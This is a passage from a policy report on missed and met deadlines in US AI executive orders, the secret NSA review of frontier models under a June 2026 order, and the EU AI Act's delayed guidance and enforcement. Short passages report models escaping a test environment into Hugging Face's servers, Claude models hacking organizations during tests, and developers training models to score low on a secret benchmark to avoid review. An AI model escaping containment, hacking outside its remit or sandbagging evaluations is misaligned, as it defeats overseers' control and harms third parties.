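New hiring can explain little of the early improvement. In its 2024 audit, GAO reported that the White House expected agencies to hire at least 100 AI specialists by that summer, but the 90-day and 180-day checks were already over by then. Agencies must have met most of the early deadlines with existing staff. That may have delayed other work, but none of these audits measured what those staff would otherwise have done.

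Clearer instructions probably helped. Stanford HAI noted that the 2023 order defined tasks, responsibilities and timelines much better than the earlier orders. Vague instructions had clearly caused problems before, when agencies did not know whether they had to write a plan or what belonged in an inventory. But clarity was not enough by itself, since OMB missed its deadline under the AI in Government Act even though the law specified exactly what OMB had to write and by when.

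The White House also paid much closer attention to the 2023 order. It set up an AI Council to coordinate the work, which met every four to six weeks, and a hiring task force that at first met weekly. OMB's record is the best evidence that this attention mattered, because the same office had neglected a similar assignment from Congress. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two deadlines, and officials might have given AI more attention after that under any president.

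Outside scrutiny may have contributed too. After Stanford's first audit came out in December 2022, eight agencies published inventories or explained why they had none, and Congress held hearings and asked agencies for regular updates. Stanford HAI credits public tracking with part of the later improvement, but it was judging the influence of its own work. Lawrence and colleagues pointed out that all but one of the agencies known to have published an inventory after the audit were among the major agencies whose finances OMB oversees closely. White House pressure could therefore have been the more direct cause.

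Timing probably mattered as well. Trump signed the 2020 order after losing the election, so most of its deadlines fell during Biden's presidency. Biden remained in office for almost 15 months after signing his 2023 order. A president who signs an order early enough in a term has time to question agencies that miss its deadlines.

White House attention seems the most likely main cause, and clearer tasks seem to have helped by making it easier for officials to see who was behind schedule. If so, a future order with equally precise deadlines could still fail under a White House that loses interest.

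### What the repeal left in place

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which ended any requirements that agencies had not finished. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to put AI companies' reports on a regular schedule but had not finalized it, so when the order's reporting requirement for the most powerful models ended, there was no rule to replace it.

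The guidance documents outlasted the order. OMB's memo remained in force until OMB replaced it on April 3, 2025. Trump had ordered a revision within 60 days on January 23, so the replacement was about ten days late. The new memo kept the chief AI officers and many of the safeguards, but applied the safeguards to a single category of "high-impact" AI instead of separate categories for safety and rights. OMB replaced the original because the new president wanted a different policy, so the replacement is weak evidence of whether haste had made the original a poor one.

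NIST's profile also remained available as voluntary guidance. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework that the profile extends. Such a revision could affect several of the profile's 12 risks, including harmful bias and environmental impacts, but would not require NIST to change its advice on weapons or computer security.

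The mandates of 2019 and 2020 outlasted the 2023 order, although agencies had followed them less closely. GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025) lists both of Trump's early orders and the AI in Government Act among the sources of agencies' current AI duties. In 2023, GAO made 35 recommendations for completing the work that the early mandates required, and agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025.

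## Two presidential AI orders, December 2025 and June 2026

President Trump's later AI orders also set short deadlines. An order from December 2025 aimed to limit state AI laws, and agencies missed three of its deadlines. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up government testing of AI models that are unusually good at hacking. The White House said it had finished the main task on time, but it declined to publish the result.

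### Three tasks due on March 11

The December order set out to replace a growing number of state AI laws with one national policy. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* describes three tasks that were due on March 11, 2026:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had to issue guidance on how that law applies to AI models. The guidance had to cover when federal law could override state laws that "alter their truthful outputs".
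- The Commerce Department had to publish a review of state AI laws and refer the "onerous" ones to a Justice Department task force on AI litigation.
- Commerce also had to write rules tying federal broadband money to state AI laws, so that states with certain laws could lose funds.

In late April, more than six weeks after the deadline, the agencies had not completed or announced any of the three. An FTC spokesman said the commission's statement would come out "very soon", and Commerce did not comment.

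Commerce's delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The FCC had to consider a national reporting standard for AI that would override conflicting state laws, but its 90-day period would start only after Commerce had identified those laws.

Axios described these as tough assignments on a tight timeline, because the agencies had to devise new policies that would hold up in court. An FTC statement could not by itself cancel a state law, and after *Loper Bright* the commission could not count on judges to accept its reading of the statute. Commerce's review could become evidence in lawsuits over the laws it criticized. Congress provided the broadband money to build networks, so Commerce would have to show that it had the authority to attach AI conditions to that money. Dozens of states were still considering AI bills, so any list of laws would soon be out of date.

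Other parts of the policy did move forward. In March, the White House sent Congress a four-page recommendation for a federal law that would override state AI laws. Axios described it as more a list of priorities than a concrete plan. By early June, the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The department did not need Commerce's list for that, since xAI had already chosen the law to challenge. White House officials also called legislators in Republican-led states to get AI bills changed.

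White House attention was probably the main reason agencies did so well under Biden's 2023 order. It was not enough here, even though Axios listed overriding state AI laws among the administration's biggest AI priorities. The White House could write a four-page recommendation or call a legislator without having to defend the result in court. The three late documents were more open to legal challenge, and closer supervision would not have made the legal problems easier to solve.

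### What the June order required

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the *Federal Register* as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set five tasks due within 30 days and three due within 60. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed the tasks and lead agencies on July 9, a week after the first deadline, but did not report which tasks were finished. In the table, CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, and NSA is the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems.

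| Task | Lead agency | Due in 2026 | What is known of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritize the defense of national security computer systems | Committee on National Security Systems | July 2 | Unconfirmed; the order requires no document |
| Prioritize the defense of military computer systems | Department of Defense | July 2 | Unconfirmed; the order requires no document |
| Issue security directives for civilian agencies and expand access to AI-enabled defenses | CISA | July 2 | Unconfirmed |
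| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury | July 2 | White House announced it on July 14 |
| Determine whether grant money is available for AI that detects vulnerabilities | Office of Management and Budget | July 2 | Unconfirmed; the order does not require publication |
| Expand cybersecurity hiring through Tech Force, a federal recruitment program | Office of Personnel Management | August 1 | Unconfirmed |
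| Develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold | NSA | August 1 | Unconfirmed; the test is secret |
| Design a voluntary framework for government access to models before release | Treasury | August 1 | White House reported it complete on August 3 but did not publish it |
| Prioritize prosecution of AI-assisted cybercrime | Department of Justice | None | Continuing duty |

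The lead agencies are those the Congressional Research Service listed first, but the order assigned the last two August tasks jointly to Treasury, the NSA and CISA.

Several of the 30-day tasks were worded so loosely that an agency could hardly fail them. For example, an official can "prioritize" the defense of a network by sending a memo. Forming the clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, was a more concrete task. The White House named it GOLD EAGLE. The announcement came 12 days after the deadline but stated that the clearinghouse had "already begun to intake" reports of flaws, so agencies may have formed it on time.

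*Complaint* (2026), by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for records about the order, objects that the White House named no participating companies and gave no terms or legal basis. The clearinghouse depended on a law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress extended it, and an administration official said at the launch that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Funding was also uncertain, since the order relied on existing budgets and Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

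### How a model goes through the review

Section 3 of the order describes a four-stage process that begins with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model for review.

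The director of the NSA then decides whether the model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". The director must consult the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, defense officials and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy in the White House. A developer can ask for a decision while still building the model. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, contrasts the secret threshold with the EU AI Act's public criteria for classifying AI systems.

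If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as 30 days before public release, which comes later. The framework must include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property.

Finally, the developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A water company, for example, could use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get access to it. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners.

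The order also does not specify what happens if the NSA finds something alarming. It states that section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. On paper, a developer could decline to take part, or hand over its model and then release it regardless of what the testers found.

In practice, refusing could hurt a company. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the arrangement a "soft compliance system" in Gao (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Ji argued that a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also describes the framework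 as voluntary in name only.

Bargaining seems to have determined the length of the access period. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, secured a shorter, 30-day period and a voluntary framework, while others pushed for a mandatory one. The article gives no indication that anyone had worked out how long the tests would take. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could be too short to identify risks.

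### What companies learned in August

On Monday, August 3, two days after the deadline, a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. The reported statement did not indicate whether the NSA's classified benchmark was also ready. Without a benchmark and a threshold, there would be no settled way to determine which models the framework covered.

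OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reports that they asked to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference. The White House agreed. An A/B test compares two versions of a product, usually by giving them to different users.

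More than ten companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, sent representatives to a closed meeting on August 4. They learned that the government would store models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who used them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Officials from several offices would take part in the reviews. Gao reports that advisers also told the companies the government would not, for now, test open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

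An early check could matter most for the models this exclusion leaves out, because a company cannot recall downloaded copies the way it can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. If an open-weight model became capable enough to meet the NSA's threshold, the government would have no agreed way to examine it before its release.

It was unclear whether the companies had seen a finished document. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the companies reviewed the "current draft" and discussed holding another event. Gao wrote that participants were still discussing whether they needed a second meeting to settle details. More than a week after the deadline, the White House science office was still working on testing standards, and officials had not decided what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations. The National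 Cyber Director and the secretaries of the Treasury and Commerce were leading the work together, with nobody in overall charge.

The White House could still have been telling the truth, because the order required agencies to "design" a framework within 60 days, and a short document describing the process would satisfy that. But a company with a model ready for testing would also have needed to know which tests the model would face and who would run them.

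### What the public could see

Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued four agencies on September 1. The White House science office soon released 132 pages. Marcus (2026) found that almost all of them were blacked out, apart from the names of two officials involved in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

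The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the government later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter dated October 30, it withheld all 60 pages that it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the letter, which lists 30 records:

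- a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models"
- a seven-page draft executive order dated May 24, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority
- 28 messages to AI companies, dated June 25 to September 17, that named the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model

The index supports the White House's claim that it met the deadline, since the framework is dated one day before it was due. The index also shows that officials were approving trusted partners more than five weeks before the framework existed. They had worked with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google had given the government early access to a cybersecurity model the same month. The framework therefore put in writing a process officials were already running. That would have made the 60-day deadline more realistic, much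 as early drafts helped the Office of Management and Budget and NIST meet Biden's deadlines.

The government said it drew the partner names from confidential customer lists. If partners come mainly from those lists, a hospital or software project that does not already buy from a leading AI company may have little chance of being chosen. Stan (2026) similarly argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out. A coalition of groups from the left and right has called for the rules to be published.

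On September 30, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a separate four-point pledge on internal controls and independent audits. But the pledge does not reveal how the government tests a model under the June order or which models qualify.

### Whether a met deadline shows quality

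The framework's date is evidence that it was finished on time, but judging most aspects of its quality, including completeness, requires reading it. The order required the framework to cover at least eight subjects, including how a developer asks whether its model qualifies, how the government protects the model and how the parties choose partners. The framework is seven pages long, which leaves less than a page for each subject. A short document can still be good, especially if companies sign more detailed agreements later, but outsiders cannot check whether this one omits anything. The Government Accountability Office could check the 2024 memo on agencies' use of AI against Biden's order because its auditors had the memo's text.

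Consultation is easier to judge. Three leading developers commented on the draft and won at least one change, and other companies reviewed the framework around the time of the deadline. The public had no chance to comment, whereas under Biden's order it had about five weeks to comment on each of the two main guidance documents. Developers know their models well, but they have an interest in a light review. Independent security researchers might have noticed weaknesses that the developers missed or preferred not to mention.

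In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy complained that researchers working on such escapes could not tell whether the government tests for them. The order gives some reason to doubt that the government does. It provides for access in the last 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners, but a model can escape during testing long before then.

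Usefulness also depends on the company. Those at the August meeting could begin to prepare, but those not invited had no text to work from. A smaller developer might not know that its model was close to the threshold until the NSA told it.

The White House's assurance is weak evidence by itself. Stanford researchers could confirm only about half of the tasks that the Biden White House reported as complete in early 2024. The June framework has received even less outside scrutiny.

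The two Trump orders also suggest that meeting a deadline may reflect the ease of the task more than the ability of the agency. Commerce had to publish its review of state laws, and the states it criticized would have had good reason to look for mistakes. The June framework was not binding and did not have to be public, and outsiders could not enforce the order in court. Officials had 60 days for the framework and about three months for the state-law tasks, but the framework was probably much easier to finish.

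### The case for secrecy

The argument for keeping the benchmark secret is strong. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid review, and a hostile government could learn which methods of attack the NSA considers important. If the names of trusted partners were published, hackers would know which organizations had early access to a powerful cyber tool. Companies might hesitate to share customer lists or unreleased models if they expected the details to become public. The Congressional Research Service noted that government systems holding so much sensitive information could become a target.

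These reasons apply less well to the framework's procedures. Protect Democracy wanted the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the participants' identities and the criteria for access, and stressed that it was not asking for the classified benchmark or thresholds. Identifying trusted partners could create a security risk, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how a developer applies for review or how officials settle disagreements.

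The government's explanation also changed. In August, a White House official suggested that the framework was unclassified but said this was no reason to share it with everyone, according to Axios. In October, the government cited national security and relied partly on an exemption for classified information. Officials may have classified the framework in the meantime, or the August statement may have been inaccurate. The government also cited an exemption that covers presidential communications, legal advice and internal deliberations. A finished framework does not seem much like internal deliberation, but it might qualify as a presidential communication or legal advice. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

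Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. As a compromise, the government could publish the procedures and withhold the benchmark, the threshold and the most sensitive names. Congressional auditors with security clearances could check the withheld material without releasing it.

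### One agency sets the standard and applies it

Secrecy matters more because the NSA director has the final say on both the threshold and which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside with the expertise to catch errors. A threshold set too high could let a dangerous model escape review, while one set too low would needlessly delay developers, and either mistake could go unnoticed for months. PBS reported a related concern from Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, who supported the order overall but thought it was too vague about how the NSA would choose models.

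Many regulators both set standards and apply them. The FDA does so for drugs, but it can seek advice from outside committees, and researchers can compare its approvals with later safety problems. The NSA has an advantage in judging hacking tools because cyber operations are part of its work. It is unknown whether the NSA has enough people and computing power to test each new frontier model. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would receive and which organizations would do the technical work.

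The federation proposes giving part of the job to federally funded research and development centers. These are independent organizations, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, that do long-term technical work for the government. The Department of Defense would designate some of them to assess the evaluation standards, and federal agencies with security clearances would keep the final decision. The proposal is modeled on FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorize it.

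The centers already have secure facilities, technical staff and defense contracts, so the government could use them without publishing the benchmark. Because their outside work is limited, they don't depend on AI developers for money. But many depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they were checking. Congress could reduce that problem by having the assessors report to it as well.

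An outside assessment would also take time and money, as the federation acknowledges. Adding one to every model review could use up much of a 30-day access period. It would be more practical for the centers to check the benchmark and threshold in advance, then examine a sample of the NSA's decisions afterward.

The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A power company could then see whether it qualified and prepare an application. NIST would not have to reveal the benchmark or the names of existing partners.

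## The EU AI Act: fixed dates, late guidance and a new regulator

The US orders set deadlines mainly for agencies. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also fixed the dates when companies' duties would begin, whether or not the official guidance was ready. When the guidance was late, companies lost the time they needed to prepare. In July 2026, the EU postponed many of these duties, days before the first was due to take effect.

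### Two sets of dates

The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. The European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024) sets out the original timetable, which phases in the Act's duties. Bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2, 2025. Duties for providers of general-purpose models applied from August 2, 2025, although the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not fine them until a year later. Most other duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices on August 2, 2027.

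The heaviest duties outside general-purpose models concern "high-risk" systems. Some do sensitive jobs, such as ranking job applicants, and others are safety components of products that EU law already regulates. Their providers have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, and make the systems accurate and secure. The Act states these duties in general terms, so companies needed three kinds of documents to explain them:

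- A code of practice describes how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties. Companies choose whether to sign it.
- Guidelines give the Commission's non-binding reading of the law, including which systems count as high-risk.
- Harmonized standards are technical specifications from European standards bodies. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching parts of the Act.

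| Product | Due | Delivered | Duty that depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | May 2, 2025 | July 10, 2025 | Duties of model providers, from August 2, 2025 |
| Guidelines on high-risk systems | February 2, 2026 | Draft on May 19, 2026; final version planned by the end of 2026 | High-risk duties, originally from August 2, 2026 |
| Harmonized standards | April 2025, later August 2026 | Quality management standard adopted July 12, 2026; delivery of standards projected for the second half of 2026 | High-risk duties, originally from August 2, 2026 |

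Even if both documents had been published on schedule, companies would have had only three months with the code and six with the guidelines before the duties began. They also had little means of enforcing the schedule. EU law allows lawsuits over an institution's failure to act, but private parties generally cannot use them to demand a non-binding document. The AI Act's duties began automatically, like the penalty in a US hammer provision, but they put pressure on companies rather than on the officials who were late.

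### The code of practice

The European Union's *Article 56 Codes of practice* (2024) required the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, to encourage and facilitate the writing of codes of practice. The codes had to cover matters such as how much detail a company should publish about its training data. If no adequate code was ready by August 2, 2025, the Commission could write binding common rules instead. This gave companies a reason to cooperate, because they had more influence over a code than they would have over the Commission's rules.

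The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants contributed. The work began in September 2024 and produced three drafts, in November, December and March 2025. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the comment period for the second ran over the Christmas holidays.

The first draft left many questions open, and later versions filled in the details and then cut them back. The third draft contained two commitments for all providers, on transparency and copyright, and 16 for providers of the most capable models. The final code reduced the 16 to ten. The third draft also moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that companies must always assess to a list that they only had to consider. The final code kept four mandatory risks: chemical, biological, radiological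 and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Civil society groups objected to the weaker treatment of fundamental rights, and some complained that the largest developers had separate meetings with the drafters. Meta refused to sign the final code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. They worried about unclear and overlapping rules as well as the timetable. The Commission refused at the time.

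The code came out 69 days late and 23 days before the duties began. That left very little time to build a compliance system, but the largest developers had taken part in drafting it and already had safety policies. They also had a year before the Commission could fine them. By mid-September, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

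The extra ten weeks probably helped more companies accept the code, but it is less clear whether they improved it. Fewer commitments may be easier to follow, but the companies that had to follow them had good reason to ask for fewer. The number of signatures therefore shows that companies found the code usable, but is weaker evidence of how well it protects the public.

### Late guidelines and standards

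The law required the high-risk guidelines to include a "comprehensive list of practical examples" of systems that are and are not high-risk, according to Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines*. These examples matter most to companies whose systems are near the boundary. A company that sells software for sorting job applications, for instance, needs to know whether it has to build a full risk management system or only document why it doesn't need one.

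The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on high-risk AI, then missed a second target. Officials said they needed more time to consider comments, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. In *AI Act Update*, the lawyers Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report that the Commission published a draft on May 19. They expect the guidelines to influence how regulators classify systems.

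The public first had five weeks to comment on the draft, until June 23. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, reports that the Commission extended the period to July 23 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. If the duties had begun on their original date, the extended comment period would have closed ten days earlier, and companies would have had to comply for months without the final text.

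The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, according to a timeline from the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments. The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had until April 2025 to finish, which gave them only nine months with the final law. The Commission later moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the high-risk duties were to begin, so companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards even if the bodies had met the new date.

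CEN and CENELEC are associations of national standards organizations, so the Commission can press them but cannot write the standards for them. At a meeting in November 2025, the Commission stressed the urgency of "long-overdue standards", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*.

A month earlier, the standards bodies had agreed to publish a draft without the usual formal vote if its enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment, was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would immediately start preparing the next version, where it would deal with any comments from the enquiry. CEN and CENELEC described this as exceptional and temporary.

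The shortcut resembles a US interim final rule, except that the drafters could read the objections before publishing. The burden falls mainly on companies, which may have to redesign their procedures when the second version appears.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was one of the first to go to enquiry. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives its adoption date as July 12, 2026 and its effective date as October 14. Adoption alone does not give companies the legal benefit. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials first check whether a standard accurately reflects the law, then submit it for listing in the *Official Journal*. A quality management standard also covers only part of what the Act requires of a high-risk system.

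### The Digital Omnibus

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk duties, with a new start date that would depend on whether standards and other support were ready. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this as a conditional delay until as late as December 2027. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

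The negotiators reached a provisional deal on May 7, 2026, and the Council gave its final approval on June 29. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, a commentary by the law firm Garrigues, calls the July 24 publication "very last minute". The amendment entered into force on July 27, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun. Until then, cautious companies had to keep preparing for the original date, even though it was widely expected to change.

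The final dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the amendment.

| Requirement | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
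| National test programs, called sandboxes, where companies can try out AI under supervision | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |

The amendment also took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission will write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery law, to apply by August 2028.

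### Whether to delay

The main argument for delay was that companies would have to spend money on compliance before they knew what the rules required. A company that guessed wrong would have to pay again once the standards appeared. The amendment's preamble cites late standards and guidance, as well as member states' slowness in setting up authorities to enforce the Act. Without those authorities, a company might not have known whom to ask, and careless competitors might not have been inspected. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes the proposal as part of a wider Commission campaign to reduce regulatory burdens and make EU companies more competitive.

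Digital rights groups opposed the wider package of changes, saying it weakened existing protections. For high-risk AI, job applicants and others have to wait 16 more months for the safeguards. Some will wait much longer because of an exemption for older systems. If a company puts a type of system on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling that type without complying until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, whereas under the original dates it would have had to comply from its first day.

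The exemption's effect depends on how often companies redesign their products. AI software changes quickly, so many systems may lose the exemption soon, though companies will have a reason to describe their updates as minor. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if the systems have not been redesigned. Data protection and discrimination laws still apply during the delay.

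The delay could also weaken later deadlines. Companies that prepared early spent money their competitors saved, and both may now expect another postponement if the standards are late again. The Commission originally proposed tying the duties to the standards, which would have reduced the risk of duties starting before the standards were ready. But companies help write the standards, so this could have given some of them a reason to work slowly, and it would have left everyone unsure when the duties would start. Fixed dates avoid both problems, but the original dates were also fixed, and they were postponed because the standards were late.

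The amendment directs the Commission to have supporting measures in place "in due time" and sets some new deadlines. Guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety laws are due by August 1, 2027, a year before the duties for those products begin. Guidance on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them is due by September 2, 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties take effect. The draft classification guidelines came out 106 days after their deadline. If the monitoring guidance is equally late, companies will get it in mid-December, after the duties have begun.

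The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for this monitoring. The amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, with the stated aim of letting companies adapt the monitoring to their own organizations.

### Staff for the AI Office

In May 2024 the Commission planned an AI Office of more than 140 people, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140*. The office took about two years to reach that number, and much of its staff works outside regulation and safety, in units such as those for robotics, health and AI for societal good.

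| Time | Whole office | Staff working on regulation or safety |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2025 | About 85 | About 30 implementing the Act |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not given |
| First half of 2026 | More than 140 | More than 40 in the safety unit |
| July 2026 | Not given | 71 in the compliance and safety units |

The first row comes from Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, who called the office "massively understaffed". The second comes from Transformer. The third comes from the Commission's reply to a parliamentary question, reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The figure of 71 comes from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

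The number of people working on enforcement has therefore roughly doubled since early 2025, though the categories don't match exactly. Voss wanted more than 200. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare. By comparison, UK AISI, which has no law to enforce, had about 250 staff in August 2025.

Just before enforcement began, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. Politis said about 40 posts in the two units would become available during 2027. These are probably the same posts. If so, the office started enforcing the law before the new staff arrived. Even with them, the two units will have about 110 people.

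Pay is one reason hiring has been slow. Transformer found job postings offering the equivalent of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes. These are good salaries by European standards, but technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than a million dollars a year. EU pay scales leave little room to offer experts more. Commission staff must also be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. Recruitment takes months, and some candidates accept other jobs in the meantime.

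The office recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit hired people from Oxford, Google and UK AISI. Senior posts were harder to fill, and the safety unit still had no head in autumn 2025. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until August 2026. The post was empty for most of the code's drafting and for the first year of the duties the code explained.

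Under the 2026 amendment, the office also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those that are part of the largest online platforms and search engines. If a national authority asks it to look into one of these systems, the office has four months to say whether it will act. The amendment states that the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. The office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules for these systems. Unlike the FDA's user fees, that money comes only after a violation, so the office cannot use it to hire people in advance.

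### Outside experts and access to models

The office can offset some of its staff shortage with outside help. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises it and the national authorities, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The panel first met only shortly before enforcement began. In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided by type of risk.

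*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can evaluate an AI model. The Commission first adopts a decision stating what access it needs and by when. It can ask for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and for as much access as the company gives its own employees. It can also make the company turn off logging so that the company cannot see which tests are run. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, choosing them from panel members or a standing list, or through a tender. It must consider the experts' links to any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months.

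The regulation requires experts to be independent, and the Commission must weigh their links to the companies that make frontier models. These rules could be hard to apply, because many people who know how to test such models have recently worked for or with those companies. The Commission will find fewer qualified evaluators if it applies the rules more strictly.

On paper, the EU's powers are much stronger than the voluntary US framework of June 2026. The EU can fine a company for blocking an evaluation, even if the model turns out to be safe. The Commission could not yet impose such fines when the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model. According to The Next Web, the EU asked for months before the company agreed in June 2026.

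There are still gaps in enforcement. The procedural regulation took effect on August 10, eight days after the enforcement powers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* reports that enforcement for models on the market before August 2025 starts only in August 2027. Older models are usually less capable, so the second gap should matter less each month.

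### The first months of enforcement

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. In urgent cases it can act before opening formal proceedings, and can keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

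Two incidents tested the new regulator almost immediately. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped into Hugging Face's servers. Days later, Anthropic said that its Claude models had hacked three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted by Euronext said both companies had told the Commission before going public.

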